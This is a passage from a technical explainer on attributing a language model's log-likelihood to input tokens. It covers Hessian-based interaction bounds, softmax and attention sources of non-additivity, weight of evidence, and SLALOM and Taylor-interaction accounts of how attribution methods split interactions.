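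$$m(\{i,j\}) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 D_i^\top H_{ij}(X_0 + sD_i + tD_j)\, D_j \; ds\, dt.$$

The two dials trace out a rectangle whose corners are the four entries of the subset table for this pair. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) relates the values at these corners to the cross-derivative. For a very small rectangle, the combination of the four values divided by the area approximates the cross-derivative. For a large one, the combination is zero exactly when a single plane passes through all four values, which means the two features are additive.

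Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*, prove the identity for sets of any size. For example, the interaction of three tokens is the integral of a third-order cross-derivative over a box. They also prove that if a pair's cross-derivative is zero throughout the region, every interaction containing both variables is zero. So if $D_i^\top H_{ij} D_j$ is zero for every pair and every setting of the dials, all the interactions are zero and the log-likelihood is additive over every subset.

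When the cross-derivatives are small but not zero, Ba and colleagues' bound on an interaction doubles with each token added to the set. If a pair's cross-derivative stays within ±0.01 nats, the pair's interaction is also within ±0.01, the interaction of any triple containing the pair is within ±0.02, and that of any set of four containing it is within ±0.04. The bound doubles because a triple's interaction is the pair's interaction with the third token visible minus the pair's interaction with that token masked, and the two can have opposite signs. The sum of these bounds over every subset of a long prompt would be too large to be useful.

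For the gap itself there is a better bound. Restore the tokens in order and compare each token's effect on arrival with its unmask-one effect. The difference comes from the tokens already visible, and each of those contributes one double integral of the kind above. The unmask-one gap is therefore exactly

$$\sum_{i<j} \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 D_i^\top H_{ij}\Big(X_0 + \sum_{k<i} D_k + sD_i + tD_j\Big) D_j \; ds\, dt.$$

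If $M_{ij}$ is the largest magnitude of the pair's cross-derivative in the region, the gap is at most $\sum_{i<j} M_{ij}$, with no third-order terms left over. Comparing each token's effect on arrival with its mask-one effect gives the same bound for the mask-one gap. The region has as many dimensions as the prompt has tokens, so nobody can search all of it in a real model. Checking the blocks at several points can't prove that they are small everywhere, though it can reveal places where they aren't.

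### Blocks that vanish at a single point

A zero cross-derivative at the baseline alone guarantees nothing. Consider $g = x_1^2x_2^2$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and a full input of $(1,1)$. The function is zero unless both variables are visible, so both unmask-one effects are zero and the entire change of 1 is interaction. The cross-derivative is $4x_1x_2$, which is zero at the baseline. So are the gradient, the rest of the Hessian and all the third derivatives. The exact formula gives the right answer:

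$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 4st \; ds\, dt = 1.$$

The cross-derivative at the full input is 4, four times the true interaction. At the other endpoint, it gives an estimate of 0.

The Hessian can also be zero at both the baseline and the input even when the features interact. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, consider a network with two binary features whose output is high when exactly one feature is on and low otherwise. If high is 1 and low is 0, the interaction is −2. But the function is flat around all four inputs, so the Hessian is zero at each and all the curvature lies between them. For this reason, their method, Integrated Hessians, integrates second derivatives along the path from the baseline to the input.

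One can also wrongly infer a gap from nonzero off-diagonal blocks. The function $x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ is zero at all four corners, so under masking its variables have no effect and do not interact. Yet its cross-derivative is $1 - 2x_1$, which is 1 at the baseline and −1 at the full input and averages to zero. Vanishing blocks are therefore sufficient for additivity but not necessary.

The double-integral formula doesn't apply to functions with sharp corners, such as ReLU, which many older networks use. ReLU returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals 1 when both variables are 1 and 0 when either is 0, so its interaction is 1, but its second derivatives are zero everywhere except along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, where they don't exist. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing second derivatives.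 Many recent language models already use smooth activation functions. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, a study of Taylor approximations inside language models, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out that the common choices GELU and SiLU are smooth, as is softmax, and that normalization layers are smooth except near inputs with zero variance.

*H-Sets* (2026) uses the Hessian to find which pixels interact but not to measure how strongly, because second derivatives at one point can understate an interaction. Detection can fail for the same reason, as with $x_1^2x_2^2$, but checking more than one point can reduce the risk.

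### Computing the pair terms

No one needs to build the full Hessian to compute these terms. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to multiply it by any vector exactly, for about as much computation as a gradient takes. The pair terms for one token $j$ then take four steps:

1. Run the model at the baseline and compute the gradient of the log-likelihood for all the embeddings, keeping the intermediate results so that the software can differentiate a second time.
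2. Make a vector that has $D_j$ in token $j$'s position and zeros everywhere else, and take its dot product with the gradient. This gives a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to all the embeddings. The result is the Hessian-vector product, and its part for token $i$ is $H_{ij}D_j$.
4. Take the dot product of each part with the corresponding $D_i$.

The last step gives $D_i^\top H_{ij} D_j$ for every token $i$ at once, including $j$'s own diagonal term. Repeating the procedure for each token $j$ covers every pair. A prompt of 512 tokens has 130,816 pairs but needs only 512 Hessian-vector products. Measuring these pairs exactly, from the four corners of each rectangle, would take one forward pass per pair, plus 513 for the single tokens and the baseline.

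But the Hessian saves little compute if only the gap is needed. The exact unmask-one gap for 512 tokens takes 514 forward passes, each requiring less compute than a Hessian-vector product. The pair terms are useful mainly because they show which tokens are responsible for the gap.

If only the total of the pair terms matters, far fewer products are enough. A single product with the full change $D$ gives

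$$D^\top H D = \sum_i D_i^\top H_{ii} D_i + \sum_{i \neq j} D_i^\top H_{ij} D_j,$$

which mixes the diagonal terms with the pair terms. To estimate the diagonal total separately, flip a fair coin for each token, multiply its whole embedding change by $+1$ or $-1$, and compute the same quantity with the new vector. The diagonal terms don't change, because the sign appears twice in each. Every pair term is multiplied by the product of two independent signs, which averages to zero. The average over many rounds of coin flips therefore approaches the diagonal total. Subtracting it from $D^\top H D$ and halving the result gives the second-order estimate of the gap.

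All 4,096 numbers in a token's embedding must share one sign. Giving each number an independent sign would also remove the interactions between numbers within the same token, which are part of that token's diagonal block.

Statisticians call this the Girard–Hutchinson estimator. *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) gives its variance for one round, which in this setting is $2\sum_{i\neq j}(D_i^\top H_{ij} D_j)^2$. The diagonal terms add no noise, however large they are. After $m$ rounds, the estimated gap has a standard error of

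$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i<j} (D_i^\top H_{ij} D_j)^2}.$$

Suppose each of the 4,950 pair terms in a 100-token prompt is 0.002 nats. They add up to 9.9 nats, and 25 rounds estimate this total with a standard error of about 0.03 nats. If half of the terms were negative, the total would be zero and the standard error would be the same. The estimate would then show that the total is small but give no information about the individual pairs. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) describes the estimator as suited to crude estimates accurate to a few digits. With 100 rounds, an analyst could instead compute every pair term for this prompt exactly.

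### Masking as a large step

These calculations give the exact second-order terms, but those terms may approximate the effect of masking poorly. If the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the error of a second-order expansion is at most $L\|D\|^3/6$. We can't shrink the step to make this error negligible, because masking a token always moves its embedding the full distance to the mask embedding.

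The total change also involves a longer step than any single-token effect. If 400 tokens all move by the same distance, their combined movement is 20 times as long as one token's, and the error bound is 8,000 times as large. This is a worst case, but it means an expansion can be accurate for each unmask-one effect and still be inaccurate for the whole prompt.

Zero embeddings can also cause problems at normalization layers, which rescale each token's vector to a standard size. An embedding of zeros has zero variance, where Zhang and Wang's smoothness condition can fail. Implementations add a small constant to prevent division by zero, so the derivatives remain finite, but they can be very large. In a model that doesn't add position vectors to its embeddings, the all-masked baseline is exactly this point, and a Hessian computed there can poorly approximate the model's behaviour even a short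 distance away. A mean embedding usually avoids this problem, although the step remains large.

### Evidence from internal activations

Zhang and Wang tested how well Taylor expansions predict the effect of finite changes in language models. They changed internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, rather than the embeddings of input tokens. Their results are therefore evidence about whether second-order approximations can work in these models, but they don't measure the additivity gap for masked tokens.

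The experiments used models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1), with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. Each experiment compared two matched prompts, such as a sentence and the same sentence with a name swapped. Zhang and Wang measured the true effect of a component, such as an attention head, by activation patching. They inserted the component's activation from one prompt into the run on the other and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. Attribution patching estimates this effect from the gradient alone. Adding $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the Hessian, gives a second-order estimate.

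Across all attention heads, the second-order term usually reduced the error, and the median fell from 5.1% to 1.3% in GPT-2 and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. The results for the residual stream are closer to those for token embeddings. The residual stream is the vector at each token position that starts as the token's embedding and to which every layer adds its output. Changing the whole vector gave a median gradient-only error of 42% in GPT-2 and 45% in Pythia-410M, and the second-order term reduced both to about 14%.

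In one set of tests on Gemma-2-2B that replaced activations with zeros, which is similar to applying a zero mask, the median error fell from 18.3% to 3.8%.

Zhang and Wang also checked the cubic limit on the remaining error. For each attention head and prompt, they computed Hessian-vector products at the start, middle and end of the change and used the differences to estimate $L$. The limit held in 82.4% of cases in GPT-2 and 95.0% in Gemma-2-2B. Three points in one direction give only a lower bound on $L$, so the exceptions don't contradict Taylor's theorem. Most of GPT-2's exceptions were in its first layer, where the median estimate of $L$ was more than thirty times its typical value in the middle layers. Since token embeddings enter the model just before that layer, expansions in the embeddings may be less reliable than the overall percentages suggest. Gemma-2-2B showed no such strong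 trend across layers.

The errors are also larger than the average over all heads for the components that matter most. The following table gives the mean error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. In the factual task, it has to complete a factual statement after a random token has replaced one of its tokens.

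| Model and task | Gradient only | One second-order step | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

The five-step method divides the change into five equal parts and recomputes the gradient and Hessian at the start of each. With $K$ steps, the upper bound on the remaining error falls by a factor of $K^2$. For Pythia-410M on the name task, a single second-order step gave more than twice the error of the gradient-only estimate, while five steps gave slightly less error than that estimate.

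Even with smaller steps, errors for the leading components on the factual task remained between 32% and 64% across the five models tested. Integrated gradients, which should approach the exact effect as the number of steps increases, did about as well as the five-step method on most tasks. On the Pythia-410M name task, its error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35, so step size alone probably doesn't explain the remaining error.

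A separate comparison shows why the curvature has to come from the whole model. A neuron's local curvature is the second derivative of its activation function, which is easy to compute. Its network curvature is the second derivative of the model's output with respect to the neuron's activation, which includes the effects of all later layers. Zhang and Wang found that network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as local curvature, and that the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%. This suggests that, for token pairs, the size of an off-diagonal block is unlikely to be clear from a single layer's nonlinearity.

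These tests change one component at a time, so they concern the diagonal terms. Zhang and Wang note that patching several components together adds off-diagonal contributions $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$. They omit these contributions, which don't affect the ranking of individual components, and say that measuring them takes on the order of $n^2$ Hessian-vector products for $n$ components. When the analyst adds changes to all the activations in one computation, $n$ products are enough, because each product gives a full row of pair terms.

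The off-diagonal terms can also enter a calculation by accident. Zhang and Wang describe a way to save time by computing one Hessian-vector product for all the components together and reading each component's correction from its own part of the result. By the algebra above, component $i$'s part is $\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$, which includes its interactions with every other component. Token scores computed this way therefore contain pair terms and can't be used as estimates of unmask-one effects.

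In a later study, Zhang and colleagues found that the errors of gradient-only estimates on a single prompt tend to share a sign, and that in one GPT-2 test the four worst components accounted for 80% of the total error. Such errors accumulate when the scores are added, so the sum of gradient-based scores can differ from the total change even without any interaction. Conversely, they caution that accurate estimates for separate components don't imply an accurate prediction for changing those components together.

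## Why tokens interact inside a language model

The Hessian can show which tokens interact, but not why. The softmax at the model's output makes tokens interact even if each one adds a fixed amount to every logit. The other source of interaction is the attention, normalization and feed-forward layers that compute the logits, which combine information from several tokens.

### The output softmax

Let $z_c$ be the logit of candidate $c$ for the next token, $p_c$ its probability and $y$ the target. By the definition of softmax,

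$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

The first derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the logits is $1 - p_y$ for the target $y$ and $-p_c$ for every other candidate $c$. The matrix of second derivatives is $-(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)$, where $p$ is the vector of probabilities and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities. *Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures* (2019) gives the result in this form. The matrix is the same for every target because all the curvature comes from the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated logits, which does not depend on the target.

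Let $J_i$ be the table of derivatives of the logits with respect to token $i$'s embedding. The chain rule then gives the off-diagonal block:

$$H_{ij} = -J_i^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J_j + \sum_c \big(\mathbf{1}[c=y] - p_c\big)\,\nabla^2_{ij} z_c.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[c=y]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for other candidates, and $\nabla^2_{ij} z_c$ is the off-diagonal block of a single logit's Hessian. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (Korbit and Zanon, 2026) splits the Hessian of the training loss $-\log p_y$ in the same way. It differentiates with respect to the model's weights, but the chain rule has the same form for embeddings. Removing the minus sign from the loss reverses the sign of both terms.

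If the logits are additive over tokens, every $\nabla^2_{ij} z_c$ is zero and the second term disappears. The first term remains. To see its effect, let $a_c$ and $b_c$ be the first-order changes in logit $c$ from unmasking tokens $i$ and $j$. The first term then contributes

$$-\Big(\sum_c p_c a_c b_c - \sum_c p_c a_c \sum_c p_c b_c\Big)$$

to the pair term $D_i^\top H_{ij} D_j$. The expression in brackets is the covariance of the two sets of logit changes, weighted by the current probabilities. Tokens that favour the same candidates have a positive covariance and therefore a negative interaction. Tokens that favour different candidates have a positive interaction.

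Both terms of $H_{ij}$ shrink as the target's probability approaches 1, because the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ and the factors $\mathbf{1}[c=y] - p_c$ go to zero. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026), which applies the same split to a transformer's hidden states, bounds the second term by the distance between the predicted and reference distributions, multiplied by a measure of the logits' curvature. If a full prompt makes the target almost certain, the Hessian at that prompt can be close to zero even though the tokens interacted strongly between the masked prompt and the full one.

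### Two possible next tokens

The effect is easiest to see with only two candidates. The log odds of the target, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then equal the difference between the two logits. Suppose the log odds are 0 when every token is masked, and tokens A and B each add exactly 2.

| Visible tokens | Log odds | Probability | Log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| A or B | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
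| A and B | 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |

Unmasking both tokens raises the log-likelihood by 0.675 nats. Unmasking one token while the other stays masked raises it by 0.566, so the two unmask-one effects sum to 1.132. Masking one token while the other stays visible lowers it by 0.109, so the two mask-one effects sum to 0.218. The interaction is 0.675 − 1.132 = −0.457 nats, even though the effects on the log odds are exactly additive, with each token adding 2 to raise them from 0 to 4.

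The gap arises because a probability can't exceed 1. The log-likelihood starts at −0.693, so the two tokens together can raise it by at most 0.693 nats. Either token alone provides most of this increase, which makes them partly redundant for the log-likelihood.

With two candidates, the pair term is $-p(1-p)$ multiplied by the two changes in log odds. At the baseline, it equals $-0.25 \times 2 \times 2 = -1.0$, more than twice the size of the exact interaction. At the full input, it is $-0.07$, less than a sixth the size of the exact interaction. The exact interaction is the average of the pair term over all settings of the two dials from the previous section.

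The estimates depend heavily on where the log odds start and finish, as two further cases show.

| Starting log odds | Each token adds | True interaction | Estimate at baseline | Estimate at full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2 | −0.002 | −0.0002 | −0.010 |
| −4 | 4 | −2.650 | −0.283 | −0.283 |
| 0 | 2 | −0.457 | −1.000 | −0.071 |

When the target stays very unlikely, as in the first row, the log-likelihood and the log odds are nearly equal, so the log-likelihood is also nearly additive. In the second row, the context raises the target's probability from 2% to 98%. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small at both ends and peaks at 0.25 when only one token is visible, so checking the Hessian only at the baseline and the full input would miss about nine-tenths of the interaction.

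### More than two candidates

With more candidates, the softmax can also produce a positive interaction. Suppose the next word can be "Bridge", "Retriever" or "keeper", and all three logits start at 0. "Golden" adds 4 to "Bridge" and "Retriever", and "Gate" adds 4 to "Bridge" and "keeper". Either word alone raises the probability of "Bridge" only from 33% to 50%, because "Bridge" is still tied with one other candidate. Both words together raise it to 96%. The total change is 1.063 nats and the unmask-one effects sum to 0.793, so the interaction is 0.270. "Golden" nearly rules out "keeper" and "Gate" nearly rules out "Retriever", so the pair resembles a conjunction even though the logits are additive.

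Korbit and Zanon's main result separates these two effects. They split $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ into a part that treats all the competitors as a single alternative and a part for how the tokens move probability among the competitors. At the baseline in this example, the first part contributes −0.89 to the pair term and the second contributes 2.67, for a total of 1.78. (The true interaction is much smaller because the pair term falls almost to zero by the full input.)

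Korbit and Zanon point out that the second part is small if the target is nearly certain or if one competitor has most of the remaining probability. Its size depends on how many candidates are plausible and whether the context tokens affect them differently, so a large vocabulary doesn't necessarily make it large.

### Log odds and weight of evidence

Statisticians have long preferred log odds for combining evidence. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, a survey from 1985, defines the weight of evidence that $E$ provides for a hypothesis $H$ as

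$$W(H:E) = \log\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, this is also the change in the log odds of $H$ after learning $E$. Alan Turing used the idea in wartime codebreaking, where it let analysts combine clues by adding their scores.

For two pieces of evidence, Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, gives the rule

$$W(H:E_1 \text{ and } E_2) = W(H:E_1) + W(H:E_2 \mid E_1).$$

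The rule is always exact, but the second weight assumes that $E_1$ is already known. The rule corresponds to restoring tokens one at a time and recording each token's effect when it is restored. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, extend the sum to many features and use it to explain classifiers' predictions. They note that the order of the features can affect the scores.

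If the pieces of evidence are independent given $H$ and also given not-$H$, their order doesn't matter and each weight can be measured separately. In Good's example, a die is either fair or loaded to give a six one third of the time. Each six is twice as likely with the loaded die, so each adds $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, to the log odds of loading. If both dice are equally likely at first, the probability that the die is loaded rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one six and to 4/5 after two. The log-probability doesn't rise by equal amounts. It increases by 0.288 nats after one six and by 0.470 in total after two, which is 0.105 less than twice the first increase.

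This shortfall has a simple source. The change in log-probability compares $P(E \mid H)$ with the overall probability $P(E)$ instead of with $P(E \mid \text{not } H)$. If the evidence is independent given $H$, the interaction is

$$-\log\frac{P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2)}{P(E_1)\,P(E_2)}.$$

For this to be zero, the evidence must also be independent when we don't know whether $H$ is true. The two sixes aren't, because seeing one makes the loaded die more likely, which makes another six more likely. The same is true of any two pieces of evidence that are independent given $H$ and given not-$H$, if both bear on whether $H$ is true. So if the log odds add up because of this conditional independence, the log-probability can't, unless one of the pieces is irrelevant to $H$.

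Naive Bayes classifiers assume that features are independent within each class. Their log-probability for a class $C$ and features $D_1, \dots, D_M$ is, as Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, write it,

$$\log p(C \mid D) = \sum_m \log p(D_m \mid C) + \log p(C) - \log p(D).$$

Every term except the last, $\log p(D)$, is additive over features. This last term depends on all the features jointly and corresponds to the logarithm in the softmax. It cancels when we subtract one class's log-probability from another's. This is why *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) explains the log odds of naive Bayes and logistic regression models instead of their predicted probabilities, which don't split naturally into one term per feature.

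The cancellation works only between two specific classes. Lemaire and Clérot note that for the log odds of one class against all the rest, features must also be independent within the combined remaining classes. Mixing several classes usually breaks this independence, just as mixing two kinds of dice makes the throws dependent. The "Bridge" example shows the difference between the two cases.

| Visible tokens | Log-likelihood of "Bridge" | Log odds against both others | Log odds against "Retriever" |
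|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.099 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Golden | −0.702 | −0.018 | 0 |
| Gate | −0.702 | −0.018 | 4 |
| Golden, Gate | −0.036 | 3.307 | 4 |
| Interaction | 0.270 | 2.650 | 0 |

Switching from the log-likelihood to the log odds against all other candidates makes the interaction almost ten times as large. Only the log odds against a single alternative remove it. These log odds are the difference between the two candidates' logits, so any interaction in them must come from the layers before the softmax.

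However, such a comparison explains only why the model favours "Bridge" over "Retriever" and leaves out every other word. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues face a similar problem with classifiers that have many classes, since evidence for one disease against a hundred thousand others is hard to interpret. They rule out groups of classes in stages, for example by comparing viral with bacterial diseases first and then flu with other viral diseases.

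Text also violates the independence assumptions. Even among passages where the next word is not "Bridge", "Golden" and "Gate" appear together more often than they would if they occurred independently. A model that predicts text accurately has to account for this dependence, so its log odds generally can't be additive.

### Attention weights that sum to one

At each position, an attention head compares a query vector from that position with a key vector from each token that position can attend to. A softmax converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

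If the attention weights were fixed, the output would be a sum of separate contributions from the value vectors. But the weights depend on the scores of all the visible tokens, so unmasking a token with a high score reduces the weight on every other token, even unrelated ones.

The size of this effect depends on how the head divides its attention. For two tokens with weights $a$ and $1-a$, the second derivative of $a$ with respect to the first token's score is $a(1-a)(1-2a)$, a special case of the formula in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (2024). It is zero if the weights are equal and close to zero if one token has nearly all the weight. That paper and *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) use such formulas to derive Hessians with respect to a transformer's parameters, which describe how the parameters interact. To get the blocks for pairs of tokens, an analyst would need to differentiate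 with respect to the embeddings instead.

### A proof that transformers can't be additive

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a simplified transformer can't represent an additive function of its tokens. A function is additive in their sense if the log odds of a class equal a constant plus a weight for each token, where the weight may depend on the token's position. The proof doesn't cover functions that are constant or depend only on the first token.

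The proof uses inputs that repeat a single token, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". The simplified transformer has no positional embeddings, which are vectors that encode each token's position, so every copy of "perfect" has the same query, key and value vectors. With $k$ copies, each receives an attention weight of $1/k$, and the average of $k$ identical value vectors is that same vector. The rest of the layer therefore receives the same input for every $k$, and the output can't depend on the number of copies. An additive function with a nonzero weight for the second "perfect" gives different outputs for one copy and two, so this transformer can't represent it.

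Adding attention heads doesn't help, because each head also averages identical vectors. Adding layers doesn't help either. The first layer outputs the same vector at every position, whatever the input length, so the second layer also averages identical vectors, and so does every layer after it. The same argument applies to models such as GPT-2, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

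The result has limited scope because it compares inputs of different lengths, and most masking schemes keep the length fixed. If a head gives equal weight to all $n$ positions, its output is the sum of the value vectors divided by $n$. For a fixed $n$, this output is additive, and later layers can pass it on unchanged. A transformer's log odds can therefore be additive over every subset of tokens when masking replaces tokens with a placeholder. The proof is more relevant to deletion and blocked attention, since both change the number of tokens that share the attention weight.

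Real models also have positional embeddings, which they could in principle use to compute the length and undo the averaging. Leemann and colleagues argue that this is impossible in practice because the feed-forward layer would have to reverse the softmax for every possible input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with length. This argument is less conclusive than the proof because it relies on treating every sequence as a separate case to memorize, although multiplying an average by the length is a single rule that applies to all of them.

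Many models add a start token to every input, which creates another loophole. This token's share of the attention falls as the text gets longer, so it reveals the length even without positional embeddings. Leemann and colleagues treat it as an ordinary token in their proof.

### What trained transformers learn

The same paper tested whether unmodified transformers, with positional embeddings, learn an additive rule from data. The training texts were random sequences of words from a ten-word vocabulary, 15 tokens long on average. Each word had a fixed weight, such as 1.5 for "perfect", −1.5 for "worst" and 0 for "movie". The sum of a text's weights was the log odds of a positive label.

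Leemann and colleagues then gave the trained models inputs that repeated the word "perfect". Each repetition should have raised the log odds by 1.5. Simple fully connected networks roughly reproduced this increase, but BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost constant outputs, and adding layers made no difference.

A four-layer BERT produced the following log odds in another test.

| Input | Log odds |
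|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

If the model were additive, the first two rows would mean that "perfect" adds nothing in second position, so the log odds of "worst perfect" would be about −2.6, the same as for "worst" alone. They are actually 0.0, very close to the average of the two words' separate scores, −0.05.

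These inputs are extreme, because a random training text would almost never consist of ten copies of "perfect". The additive description worked better on sequences like those in the training data. For a two-layer GPT-2, the best linear model had a mean squared error of 0.25. The variance of the true log odds in this dataset is about 5.6, so the error is modest if the model's outputs vary by a similar amount. A linear model can thus describe typical texts fairly well but fail badly when several tokens carry the same evidence.

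### SLALOM's two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose replacing the single additive score with a Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. It gives each token a value $v_i$, which is the log odds when the token appears alone, and an importance $s_i$, which determines its weight when other tokens are present. For a set $S$ of visible tokens, the predicted log odds are

$$F(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}.$$

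This is a single attention head reduced to two numbers per token. Adding token $i$ to a set $S$ changes the prediction by

$$F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S) = \alpha_i\,\big(v_i - F(S)\big),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the token's weight in the larger set. The sign of the effect depends on whether the token's value is above or below the current average. Suppose "perfect" has a value of 2.5, "good" has a value of 1.0 and their importance is equal. "Good" alone gives log odds of 1.0, but adding it to "perfect" lowers the log odds from 2.5 to 1.75.

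If each token's presence in such a model can vary continuously between 0 and 1, the derivative of the log odds with respect to token $i$'s presence in the full text is $\alpha_i(v_i - F)$, where $F$ is the prediction for that text. These derivatives always sum to zero because $F$ is the weighted average of the $v_i$. Attribution scores based on them would therefore sum to zero even if the context had changed the log odds by 10.

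The paper instead ranks tokens by $v_i e^{s_i}$ and describes this score as proportional to the derivative, which is true only if $F$ is zero. When the text as a whole is strongly positive, a mildly positive word can have a positive score but a negative derivative.

If a model followed SLALOM exactly, an analyst could recover both scores for $n$ distinct tokens from $2n-1$ forward passes, by running each token alone and then in pairs. Leemann and colleagues found this procedure numerically unstable, so they fit the scores to the model's outputs on thousands of shortened inputs. The version they designed for accuracy creates each input by removing up to five random tokens from the original text.

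They tested the predictions on transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. They removed up to ten random tokens from a review and compared the actual change in log odds with the change each explanation method predicted. SLALOM's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network. The additive methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values), had similar errors to one another, which suggests that they may be about as accurate as one score per token allows.

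The advantage largely disappeared when only the ranking mattered. In a test that inserted the highest-scoring tokens of film reviews first, SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032, where lower is better. Additive scores can therefore rank tokens usefully even if their sums predict the model's output poorly.

These results concern the log odds between two classes, so they don't include the interactions that the output softmax adds to a log-likelihood. They also don't show that SLALOM can describe phrases, and the paper lists this gap as a limitation.

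### Feed-forward layers, negation and names

SLALOM's prediction is a weighted average of the visible tokens' values, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them. It therefore can't capture the many phrases whose effect falls outside that range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log odds of a positive review are 0 with everything masked, 2.0 with only "good" visible and −0.5 with only "not" visible. If "not good" has log odds of −1.5, no weighted average of 2.0 and −0.5 can produce it.

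The unmask-one effects sum to 1.5, but the total change is −1.5, so the interaction is −3.0. The mask-one effects are −3.5 for "not" and −1.0 for "good". "Good" therefore makes the review more positive on its own but more negative after "not".

Feed-forward layers can produce such reversals. Attention copies information about "not" to the position of "good", where it is added to the information already there. The feed-forward layer then applies a nonlinear function to this sum. For example, a neuron could apply the earlier function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ to these two words, making it active only when both are visible. If its output lowered the log odds by 3.0, it would account for the whole interaction.

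The words in a multi-word name can also interact. Thousands of people are named "Michael", and "Jordan" may refer to a country, but "Michael Jordan" strongly suggests basketball. A neuron that responds only to the combination can raise the logit of "basketball" by far more than the two words do separately.

Many recent models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, use gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two functions of the same vector. If that vector is the sum of contributions from two tokens, the product contains terms that depend on both. These layers can therefore create interactions even without a threshold like the ReLU neuron's.

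Normalization layers create interactions by rescaling. A common type divides a vector by its root mean square, which is proportional to its length. Suppose token A contributes (3, 0) to a vector and token B contributes (0, 4). Scaled to length 1, A's contribution alone becomes (1, 0), but the sum of the two becomes (0.6, 0.8). Token B lowers the first number from 1 to 0.6 even though it contributed 0 to that number before scaling.

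This effect is weak if the vector is already large compared with what one token contributes, because adding or removing that token barely changes the vector's length. Masking one token in a long prompt may therefore cause almost no rescaling. Masking the whole context can change the vector's length much more, so the scale at the all-masked baseline may differ greatly from the scale in the full prompt.

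These layers also combine the fragments of a split word, such as an unfamiliar surname, so scoring each fragment separately can produce large interactions within the word. Masking the fragments as a group keeps those interactions from adding to the gap between the summed effects and the total change, as it did for "Golden" and "Gate".

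## How attribution methods divide interactions among tokens

When tokens interact, a method that gives each token a single score can divide the interaction among them, count it more than once or leave it out. This choice determines whether the scores sum to the total change. Deng and colleagues describe fourteen methods in these terms, and their study-room classifier from earlier is a convenient test case:

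$$f = 3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}.$$

Its mask-one scores sum to 9, while its Shapley values sum to the total change of 5.

### Taylor interactions

Deng and colleagues expand the model's output in a Taylor series around the baseline. Each term is a constant multiplied by powers of the changes in the variables. The power of variable $i$ in a term is $\kappa_i$, so a term in $x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}^2$ has $\kappa_{\text{desk}} = 1$ and $\kappa_{\text{lamp}} = 2$. For a token, $\kappa_i$ is the combined power of all the numbers in its embedding. A term with two or more variables is a Taylor interaction.

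The paper proves that all Taylor interactions with the same set of variables $S$ sum to the Harsanyi dividend $m(S)$. Masking only compares the two ends of each variable's range, so it can't separate these interactions, but gradient-based methods can treat them differently.

This description requires the series to converge at the full input, which isn't guaranteed for a log-likelihood. In the earlier example with two candidates, the context raised the log odds from 0 to 4. The Taylor series of the log-likelihood around 0 converges only for log odds between about −3.14 and 3.14, so it diverges at the full context. Attribution methods still produce scores in such cases, but we can't describe them as shares of Taylor terms.

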